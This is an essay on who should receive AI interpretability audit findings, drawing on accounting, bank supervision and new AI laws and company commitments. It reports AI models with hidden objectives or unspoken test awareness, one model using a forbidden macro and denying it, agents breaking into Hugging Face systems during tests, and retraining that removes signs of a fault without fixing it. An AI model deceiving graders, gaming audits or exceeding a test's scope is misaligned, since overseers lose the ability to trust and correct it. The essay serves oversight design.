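The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1305* says the auditor must report two kinds of fault in writing to both management and the audit committee. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the accounts. The auditor should report these faults before issuing its report on the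 accounts, or during the audit if the company needs to correct them quickly.

When an audit also includes an opinion on the controls themselves, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* gives management, which runs the controls, a fuller list of deficiencies than the committee gets. The auditor reports material weaknesses in writing to both and significant deficiencies in writing to the committee. It should also give management a written account of every lesser deficiency it found, but it need only tell the committee that it has done so.

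### Suppression and adjustment

Managers suppress a finding when they hide it, water it down or press the auditor to drop it. They adjust to a finding when they change whatever the auditor examined so that it passes next time. An adjustment may be an honest repair or only a cosmetic change, and the people making it may not know which.

The audit committee model protects mainly against suppression. Managers cannot fire the auditor, cut its fee, or keep the committee from hearing about a serious weakness. If they ignore a serious illegal act, the auditor will eventually tell the SEC. The model does not prevent managers from adjusting to the findings, because it gives them the findings for that purpose.

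This makes sense in accounting because a change that satisfies the auditor usually also fixes the fault. If large payments lack a second signature, for example, managers can require one, and the auditor can check whether two people signed later payments. Interpretability audits lack this advantage because retraining can remove the signs of a fault without fixing it.

Accounting also has a few limited safeguards against managers adjusting their behavior to an audit. Auditors give the audit committee an overview of their strategy before they begin, but under the PCAOB's *AS 1301* they leave out details that would make their procedures less effective. If managers learned that the auditor would examine only payments above $50,000, for example, a dishonest manager could split a large payment into smaller ones. This safeguard protects details of the auditor's planned methods, but it doesn't limit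 what managers learn about the faults the auditor finds.

Managers must also state in writing that they did not even partly base their own assessment of the controls on the auditor's procedures. They can still know what those procedures are. The statement only covers how they used that knowledge, much like Anthropic's undertaking not to train directly against its alignment audits. Managers also know the auditor's criteria in advance, because both must use the same framework to judge the controls.

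Under *AS 2201*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether controls were effective on a particular date, usually the end of the financial year, so a company that learns of a weakness in the summer can repair it before then and receive a favourable opinion. Investors may never learn about the repair, but the committee should, because auditors report to it in writing the material weaknesses they identify during the audit. Managers must also tell the auditor whether they have resolved faults the auditor reported to the committee in earlier audits.

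A similar record would be useful for interpretability audits, because a pass after earlier failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. A committee that had received every earlier finding could tell the two apart, even without any knowledge of probes.

Under accounting rules, an auditor who finds no significant deficiencies while auditing the accounts should not say so in writing, because readers could think the audit provides more assurance than it does. Reporting that a probe found no sign of a hidden objective calls for the same caution.

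An AI company that copied the whole audit committee system, as some people have proposed, would gain protection against an executive who wanted to bury an interpretability finding. But if its auditors followed accounting practice on weak controls, they would also report the fault to management in writing, and the training team could learn the layer and direction in which a probe had detected it. The company would need a separate rule about what the training team may see.

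The two protections can also conflict. Sending a finding to many people makes it harder to suppress, because any of them can notice if no one acts on it. Restricting it to a few makes adjustment harder but suppression easier, because an executive has fewer people to persuade. An interpretability audit may therefore need a recipient who is independent enough to resist pressure from executives and who keeps the details from the training team. The accounting rules require the recipient to be independent but not to keep findings secret.

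### Are internal auditors franker with the committee?

Even an independent audit committee depends on what auditors are willing to tell it. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this willingness in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors assessed fraud risk, with some reporting to the audit committee and others to management. The researchers also varied the level of risk. If the reporting line worked as intended, auditors would be at least as willing to report a high risk to the committee as to management.

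Instead, the auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the committee. The researchers attribute this to fear, because the auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. A plausible explanation is that a high rating sent to the committee bypasses the managers the auditor works with every day, so it may look like an accusation, whereas a report to those managers can start a private conversation. Norman and colleagues also consider the committee a possible source of conflicts of interest.

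The same experiment also tested another remedy, asking auditors to break fraud risk into parts and assess each part. This did not affect internal auditors the way it affects external ones, and it did not bring the expected benefits. A more detailed scoring form may not make interpretability researchers more candid either.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) found a more complicated result in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*. They gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment, and asked them to assess the investment's risks and make a recommendation. The researchers varied whether the auditors reported to management or the committee, and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground, where people work briefly before moving into management.

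Where internal audit was a training ground for management, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. The reporting line made no significant difference to the assessments otherwise. This supports having auditors report to the committee, at least for auditors who hope for a management job. But the recommendations were evidence against it, because auditors were more favourable to the investment when they addressed the committee than when they addressed management. The researchers had not expected this.

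This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. The auditors all came from the gaming industry, and if the researchers split them evenly across the four combinations, each group had only about 20 people. They were also advising on an investment rather than assessing fraud. Still, on at least one measure in each experiment, auditors gave the committee a more reassuring message than they gave management.

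Giving the audit committee control over auditors' careers may not protect their objectivity. Hoos and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman that varied how much control the board had over promotions from internal audit to senior management. Auditors were less objective when they expected to move into management, and giving the audit committee more power reduced their objectivity further. An auditor who depends on the committee for promotion may try to please the committee instead of management.

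*Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, an Australian experiment, tested whether internal auditors would report a breakdown in their company's risk procedures. A strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to affect their willingness, but auditors who had been heavily involved in risk management were less willing to report. An interpretability researcher who helped design a model's training could be reluctant for the same reason, since the finding would partly concern their own work.

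These experiments concern internal auditors. The outside auditors covered by section 301 may not have the same fears, because they work for another firm and the committee hires and pays them. But an AI company's own researchers could have those fears if the company changes only who receives their reports.

### Do better committees produce better accounts?

Studies of real companies are somewhat more encouraging. Almaqoushi and Powell (2017) used a statistical method to combine many characteristics of audit committees into a measure of quality. Companies that scored higher on it had better financial reporting and internal controls, and higher market values.

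Ege (2013) used private data to build a composite measure of the quality of a company's internal audit, and compared it with the likelihood of management misconduct. Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct, even after he controlled for the quality of their boards, audit committees and outside auditors. An audit committee may therefore be less effective if the internal auditors who supply its information are poorly equipped.

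Neither result proves that better oversight caused better conduct. Honest managers may choose strong committees and pay for good internal auditors because they have little to hide. Ege also found that companies improved their internal audit after misconduct came to light, mainly by making it more competent. Measuring audit quality only after a scandal could therefore overstate how good the audit was during the misconduct.

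A rule that forces companies to change their committees offers a better test, because the companies did not choose the change. Accounting Today's *Research questions value of SEC and Sarbanes-Oxley independent audit committee member requirement* describes a study of 1,122 companies under such a rule, which required a fully independent audit committee with at least three outside directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to change. Among those that had to change, the proportion of independent directors on the committees rose by 21.4% within four years of the first announcement, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

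The change brought no measurable benefit. Over the 15 months in which regulators discussed and settled the rule, the share prices of companies that would have to change did not rise significantly relative to the market. Companies with a history of poor accounting, which had the most to gain, did no better. The study also found no evidence of fewer corrections to published accounts, fewer cases of fraud or less earnings manipulation in the two years after the rule took effect.

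This counts against the idea that independence alone makes a committee effective. It is weaker evidence that the rule has no effect, because serious fraud is rare and two years may be too short to detect a modest fall. Romano's 2005 review of earlier research reached a similar conclusion, though, finding that a completely independent audit committee did not improve performance in 10 of 16 studies. Given its date, the review can include little experience of the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements.

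Members' friendships with the chief executive may explain part of the disappointment with audit committees. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reports on a study of about 2,000 US companies, almost 40% of which had audit committee members with social ties to the chief executive. On those committees, nearly half the members on average had such ties, often through a club or a charity board. Members with these ties could still meet the legal test of independence.

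Chief executives may also influence who joins the committee. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) found that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee where the chief executive was powerful. Where such experts were absent, powerful chief executives were more likely to use accounting discretion to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts. The study found no sign that experts were avoiding these companies. Its results instead fit the explanation that chief executives, though barred from taking part in nominations, still influence appointments informally, including through friends on the nominating committee.

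## What happens when an AI company's board committee receives the findings?

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to give a committee of directors roughly the role that an audit committee has in accounting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

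### The White House Accord

The Accord has four layers of controls and audits, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent board committee should receive reports from the internal teams and the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any issues they identify.

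Under this wording, the external auditor examines the company's controls rather than the model. If a model had a hidden objective, the company's own monitoring would have to find it, and the auditor would report only on whether that monitoring worked. The committee would therefore depend mostly on employees to tell it about the objective. In the experiments on internal auditors, employees sometimes gave a committee a more reassuring message than they gave management.

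None of the passages Republic World quotes restricts what the training team may see. If anything, the committee's duty to have issues remedied favours disclosure, because somebody would have to change the model. If the company shelved the model instead, the training team would need to know only that decision. The quoted passages do not specify which remedy to use, or distinguish between fixing a fault and only removing its signs.

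The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't say who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

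The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to decide what trainers may see. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that study or test AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the work supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Chief executive Sam Altman had earlier promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*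 (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Goodfire's assignment is the closest to an interpretability audit. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

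This is a sensible way to fix faults, but Goodfire's checks would no longer be held out, so OpenAI would need a separate audit for its release decision.

Apollo's work could supply part of that. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. The team will see records of interventions in training, which might show how often someone repaired a model after it failed a test. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect what it can conclude.

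METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to samples from its checkpoints. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it may not publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions, which would be useful information about the reporting line.

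None of the four assignments, as thezvi quotes them, includes a report to the board. The directors may still be involved, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has protocols for oversight and resolving disputes.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is normal for a security hole, which criminals could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. When the finding is a sign of deception, the company learns of it before the public does, and the model may already pass the assessor's test by the time the report appears. Readers would need to know whether the assessor had checked the fix with a different method.

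### Commitment 8 and the case for internal audit

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a more detailed model. Companies can use this voluntary code, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter asks a company to assign responsibility for severe risks throughout the organisation. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces those risks. Executives are responsible for the risks that arise from their own work. At least one executive, who should not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the company's efforts to assess and reduce risks.

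The company must also put someone, such as a head of internal audit, in charge of assurance, meaning an independent judgement of whether its risk procedures are adequate. This person reports that judgement to the board or the other independent body, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, from outside assessors. As in the Accord, assurance is mainly about the company's procedures, so a committee could receive good assurance that interpretability audits take place without hearing what any of them found.

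In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that these developers need internal auditors because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, the risks are hard to assess, and developers do not seem to follow established practice in managing them. Internal auditors who report to the board could identify weak procedures and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk than executives might. They could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

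Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it only helps if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Capture matters most for interpretability, because the few people who can do the work usually depend on the company for access to the model, and often for their pay.

Companies also have to choose what the auditors examine. Gomez and co-authors, who compared design options in December 2025, found that audits of individual models cause the most friction and go out of date fastest. Companies keep training their models, so a finding about one checkpoint may no longer hold a week later, whereas a finding about the company's rules for using audit results can stay true for months. But a committee that received only findings about the rules could approve a model with a hidden objective because the company had followed every procedure.

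A committee could have internal auditors check the procedures throughout the year and interpretability researchers audit the model at a few fixed points. The internal auditors could also establish whether anyone had used the model audit's results to tune repairs, which examining the final weights might not reveal.

### What OpenAI's committee can do

OpenAI already has a board committee with real powers. In September 2024, the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee kept its role when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company that builds the models.

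The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. *Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. The committee's requests for more information before a final review had also delayed other models. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

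This is better evidence than a written power alone, because the committee has used the power. But the public does not know what prompted either request or what changed before the models came out.

The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. It has a right of approval over the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. A power to halt a release may not extend to halting a training run, even though the committee oversees development.

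Events in the summer of 2026 raised the more basic question of whether warnings reach the committee at all. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

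Employees may also hesitate to go to the directors themselves. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the company's handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal, but if they are right about their colleagues, fewer findings will reach the committee, whatever its formal powers. A confidential channel like the one US law requires for accounting complaints would help.

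### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic shares power over its board with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's 2023 description, the trust would have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They would be able to elect and remove some of the directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

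Choosing directors is a slow way to respond to a finding. If a probe gave evidence that a model was concealing something, the trustees could not use this power to order another audit or stop a training run. They could replace directors who ignored such findings, which might make the board more willing to act.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. If they decided it was, they had to share the decision, the supporting report and any feedback on it with the board and the trust before going ahead. Directors would see the evidence in time to object, but the policy did not require their approval for the release. Anthropic has since replaced that version. A board in this position has less power to act on findings than OpenAI's committee, which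 can halt a release itself.

### Can directors judge the evidence?

Most directors cannot tell a good probe from a bad one. A director who read one of the verbalizer's texts about Claude Opus 4.6 could easily take it too literally, or dismiss it after noticing a false detail. Executives could also commission a second analysis that explained away an unwelcome result.

OpenAI added technical expertise to its board committee in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he hopes to offer expertise and does not think the AI industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee with Kolter and Christiano can ask much better questions than an ordinary audit committee. But they are part-time directors, and checking an interpretability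 result may require new experiments on the model's weights.

The committee should retain technical advisers who work for it and have their own access to the model. US law already lets audit committees hire advisers at the company's expense. OpenAI's restructuring agreements similarly require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and staff it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. An outside interpretability firm could serve as the adviser if it reported to the committee, though it would have a conflict of interest if it also helped OpenAI's researchers debug the same run.

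Advisers could help directors who are not experts assess each finding by presenting it with the result of a second method, the known rate of false alarms and the number of earlier attempts.

### Can they act in time?

Board committees usually meet on a schedule, and training runs continue between meetings. In the Hugging Face case, cyber tests resumed ten days after staff first made the link to the test. If a committee met monthly, both events could have happened between its meetings.

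Directors can hold emergency meetings, but somebody has to decide that a finding justifies one. It would be safer for the committee to authorize a named person outside the training team, in advance, to stop a run when a finding meets an agreed threshold. Only the committee could then let the run resume. If a rule like this had covered the cyber tests in July, and someone had used it after the server crashed, the directors would have had to consider the incident before the tests restarted.

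Every false alarm leaves expensive computers idle or diverts them to other work, so the threshold for stopping a run should require more than one noisy signal, such as agreement between a probe and a separate test of behaviour. The person with the power to stop a run also needs protection from being fired by the executives in charge of it.

A halt reveals part of the finding to the training team, because they learn at once that something failed. If they change the model and the committee lets them continue, the next audit is another attempt to pass. Before anyone knows how close the model is to passing, the committee should decide how many attempts it will allow.

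### Do duties to shareholders bias them?

In an ordinary company, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who may lose a great deal if a model is delayed. At OpenAI, however, members of the Safety and Security Committee have a duty only to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The for-profit's directors too must consider only that mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

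However, all of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the for-profit's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both boards also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A legal duty to disregard investors does not remove these business ties, or the kind of friendships that seem to have weakened many audit committees.

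Even a director with no financial interest may want OpenAI to stay ahead because they believe a rival would build the technology less safely, and so could sincerely conclude that the mission favours a release. The reply to the shareholder objection is therefore only partly convincing. It would help to have more directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, and to publish the committee's reasons for allowing a release after an adverse finding.

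The Accord asks for an independent committee of "the board", but OpenAI has two boards. The for-profit's board must also have a committee of independent directors for audit and risk, so the wording could fit either that committee or the Safety and Security Committee. If the reports went to the audit and risk committee, the recipients would sit on the board that answers to investors.

Commercial pressure can influence the response to a finding even when nobody buries it. A director who wants to save an expensive run may demand that the team repair the model and have it audited again. This would count as remedying the issue under the Accord, even though a pass on the second audit would be less informative.

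### Who turns a finding into an instruction?

A board committee cannot retrain a model, so someone must turn the auditors' findings into changes the training team can make. At OpenAI, much of this happens before the directors are involved, because under the *Preparedness Framework* the Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI also draws on those recommendations when it writes its justification for accepting a model's remaining risks under its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*.

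By the time a finding reaches the directors, it may have become a recommendation that management has already accepted or rejected. The leaders who saw it first may include people responsible for training, and they will still know about the evidence even if the committee overrules them.

Auditors could instead deliver the full finding first to the committee and its advisers, who would then write a separate instruction for the training team. Companies that follow Commitment 8 already have an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or product development, and that executive could deliver the instruction. The committee would keep the original finding and could later compare the repair with the fault it was supposed to fix.

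This works better when the advisers know more about the cause. When Opus 4.6 switched languages, the advisers could have told the team to look for mismatched translations in the training data, without mentioning the verbalizer. Unspoken test awareness had no known cause, so an instruction would either name the sign that the audit measured or give the team little guidance.

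## What happens when a regulator receives the findings?

A regulator can demand information that executives might keep from a board committee, and the company cannot dismiss the regulator. But the laws that now cover the most advanced AI models mostly require reports when a company releases a model and if the model causes serious harm. A company that found signs of a hidden objective halfway through training could usually keep the finding to itself for months without breaking these laws. They also allow the company to tell its training team everything about the finding.

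### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter of the Code of Practice that contains Commitment 8 mainly covers these extra duties.

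Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. The AI Office does not have to approve the release, and with this delay it may see the evidence only after customers have the model.

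The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. Every company must assess the risk of loss of control, including through deception, and the Code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. Such a report would probably include the unspoken test awareness that auditors found in Claude Opus 4.6, but probably not the fault that made early checkpoints answer in Russian.

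Companies must also run lighter evaluations at set points during development, but they don't have to send the AI Office each result as it comes in. If auditors find a fault in March and the company repairs it before a release in June, the company could argue that the March result described an old checkpoint rather than the model it released. The better reading is that earlier failures are relevant because they make the final pass weaker evidence, but the Code does not state this explicitly. Companies don't need a Model Report for a model they never put on the market.

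When a company judges a risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to take measures to reduce the risk and then repeat the assessment before it proceeds. The Code does not limit the number of rounds, and the AI Office would need to know how many there had been to judge how meaningful the final pass was. It can ask, because companies must document their evaluations and key decisions and supply the records on request.

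The Code requires a company to describe the limitations of its safety measures. It gives the example of training on instances of bad behaviour in a way that makes later ones harder to identify, which is close to training away the signs of a fault. The AI Office therefore has good grounds to ask whether anyone has trained a model against an audit.

The Code also protects the work of outside evaluators. Before release, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. After release, it may use their results only to assess and reduce risk, and it may not train on the test inputs or outputs unless the evaluators agree. But the Code counts fine-tuning as a way to reduce risk, so a team that had read an evaluator's conclusions could still retrain the model until it passed.

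The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include powers to request information, access models and recall them. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers the Commission could obtain a finding that a Model Report had left out. It could also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and might then learn of a fault before the company did.

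### When a finding counts as an incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in European Commission draft guidance, 2025). The harm can come from a model's development as well as its use (recital 115, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Detecting a hidden objective with a probe does not harm anyone, so the finding alone is not an incident.

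When harm does occur, the reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report covers what happened and how the company responded. A root cause analysis, where interpretability evidence would be most useful, can follow. The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

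The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen under the five-day rule. The server crash inside OpenAI a week earlier, when there was still time to prevent the attack, looks more like what the Code calls a near miss. Companies need to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

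Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff in February 2026, so a worrying finding from that month could have taken until May to reach the state, and only if the company had treated it as part of such an assessment.

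Critical safety incidents have a shorter deadline of 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only one of the four kinds of incident does not involve actual harm, and it is the one most likely to cover an interpretability finding during training. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" outside an evaluation designed to provoke the deception, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

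Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro in training and then denied using it. The denial was apparently deceptive, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke deception. But misleading a grader about a macro does little to show a higher risk of mass death, so the company would probably not have had to report it. It also would not have to report a hidden objective that the model had not yet acted on, because the law covers only deception that a model "uses". An early checkpoint might also be exempt because its training had not yet passed $10^{26}$ operations.

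Under the exception for evaluations, companies do not have to report every successful attempt to make a model misbehave in the laboratory. Alarming evidence from a well-designed test for deception can also legally go unreported.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. A company therefore can't gain much time by delaying its final analysis.

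| | At release | After an incident | A finding made during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No immediate report. Goes in the Model Report if relevant to the released model |
| California | Public summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Reportable only if it shows dangerous deception in use. May appear in a quarterly summary |
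| New York, from 2027 | Public summaries | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | As in California, with the shorter deadline |

New York could go further without a new law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting requirements. That office could try to require large developers to report serious audit findings before release.

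Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that announced a clean final audit but left out nine earlier failures might break this rule, though an exception protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. These fines are small compared with the cost of a large training run. Neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

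### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that receives findings, has no regulatory powers. Companies voluntarily give it access to unreleased models, which it tests for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It reports its results to the developer, often before release, and publishes some of them. The developer still decides whether to release the model. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described fixing weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute had reported to them.

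Returning findings to the developer makes sense for safeguards, because testers can attack the repaired version in new ways and see whether it holds. With an interpretability finding, the developer's training team could remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. The institute could ask the developer to restrict who reads the finding but could not require it, and a developer that disliked the request could offer less access next time.

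### How bank supervision handles findings

Bank regulators have much more experience with confidential findings. In the United States, federal examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months and work with the largest banks all year. They can read internal records and question staff. Their report goes to the bank's board, whose members sign to confirm they have read it. The report lists a serious weakness as a "matter requiring attention", and the bank must commit to a correction, which examiners later check. If the bank does not act, the regulator can issue a binding order or a fine.

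Suppose examiners find that a bank's loss-prediction model leaves out a group of risky loans. The directors receive the finding and tell managers to fix the model. The managers show the relevant pages to the analysts who built it, so the analysts learn exactly what the examiners found, as everyone intended. At the next inspection, the examiners check that the loans are included.

Federal rules treat a bank's examination report as the regulator's property. The bank may not show it to investors or journalists, but it may share it with its own directors, officers and employees when its business requires it. The secrecy is meant to prevent panic among depositors and to let banks speak frankly with examiners. Under the same rules, an AI company would have to keep an interpretability finding from the public and its competitors, but could still give it to the training team.

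The Federal Reserve's stress tests are a closer match for what interpretability audits need. Each year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. For years it published the results but kept important details of its models secret, partly because banks could otherwise arrange their portfolios to do well on those models without becoming safer. Banks complained that they could not plan for capital requirements they could not predict, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models. An AI regulator that blocked a release because of a probe it kept secret would face the same complaint, and would find it harder to answer because the science is less settled.

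The duty to correct what examiners find is also weaker in practice than on paper. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Fed's review. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to limit what examiners can demand by reserving "matters requiring attention" mostly for practices that could cause material financial harm. A similar threshold for AI would exclude many interpretability findings. For example, a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested is a warning sign, but it isn't tied to a measurable loss.

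### What a regulator could keep from the training team

Existing AI laws mostly require the company to write the report, so its staff have usually known about a finding for weeks before the regulator reads about it. To keep the details from the training team, the regulator would have to receive them first, from its own auditors or from outside experts it had appointed, and then tell the company only its decision.

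A regulator would find it hard to withhold the evidence from a company that objected. Before the Commission fines a company under the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A developer about to lose an expensive model will want to see the evidence, and a court would probably agree that it should. The regulator could show the evidence to the company's lawyers and an outside expert who promise not to pass it on. Competition authorities already use arrangements like this when a case depends on a rival's trade secrets.

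A finding could also reach training teams at other companies. The Code requires companies to take account of risk information that the AI Office sends them, so the AI Office could use a fault found in one developer's model to warn them all. Such a warning would be valuable, and it could describe the fault without describing the probe.

### The case for a regulator

Only a regulator can compel a company to hand over records it wants to withhold. A regulator can also compare reports from different developers, so it could notice if the same kind of repair was followed by the same hidden fault at two of them. Neither developer would be likely to notice this alone. A regulator has no financial stake in a release, unlike executives with shares in the company or a certifier that wants to be hired again.

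A regulator needs people who can judge the evidence. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement published with the European Commission's text, that the AI Office had too few. They recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also wanted faster hiring and better pay, and pointed to the UK institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its office, so its funding should grow with its workload. But an examiner who hopes to return to an AI company may be reluctant to offend it, just as some internal auditors seem reluctant to offend managers when they expect a job in management.

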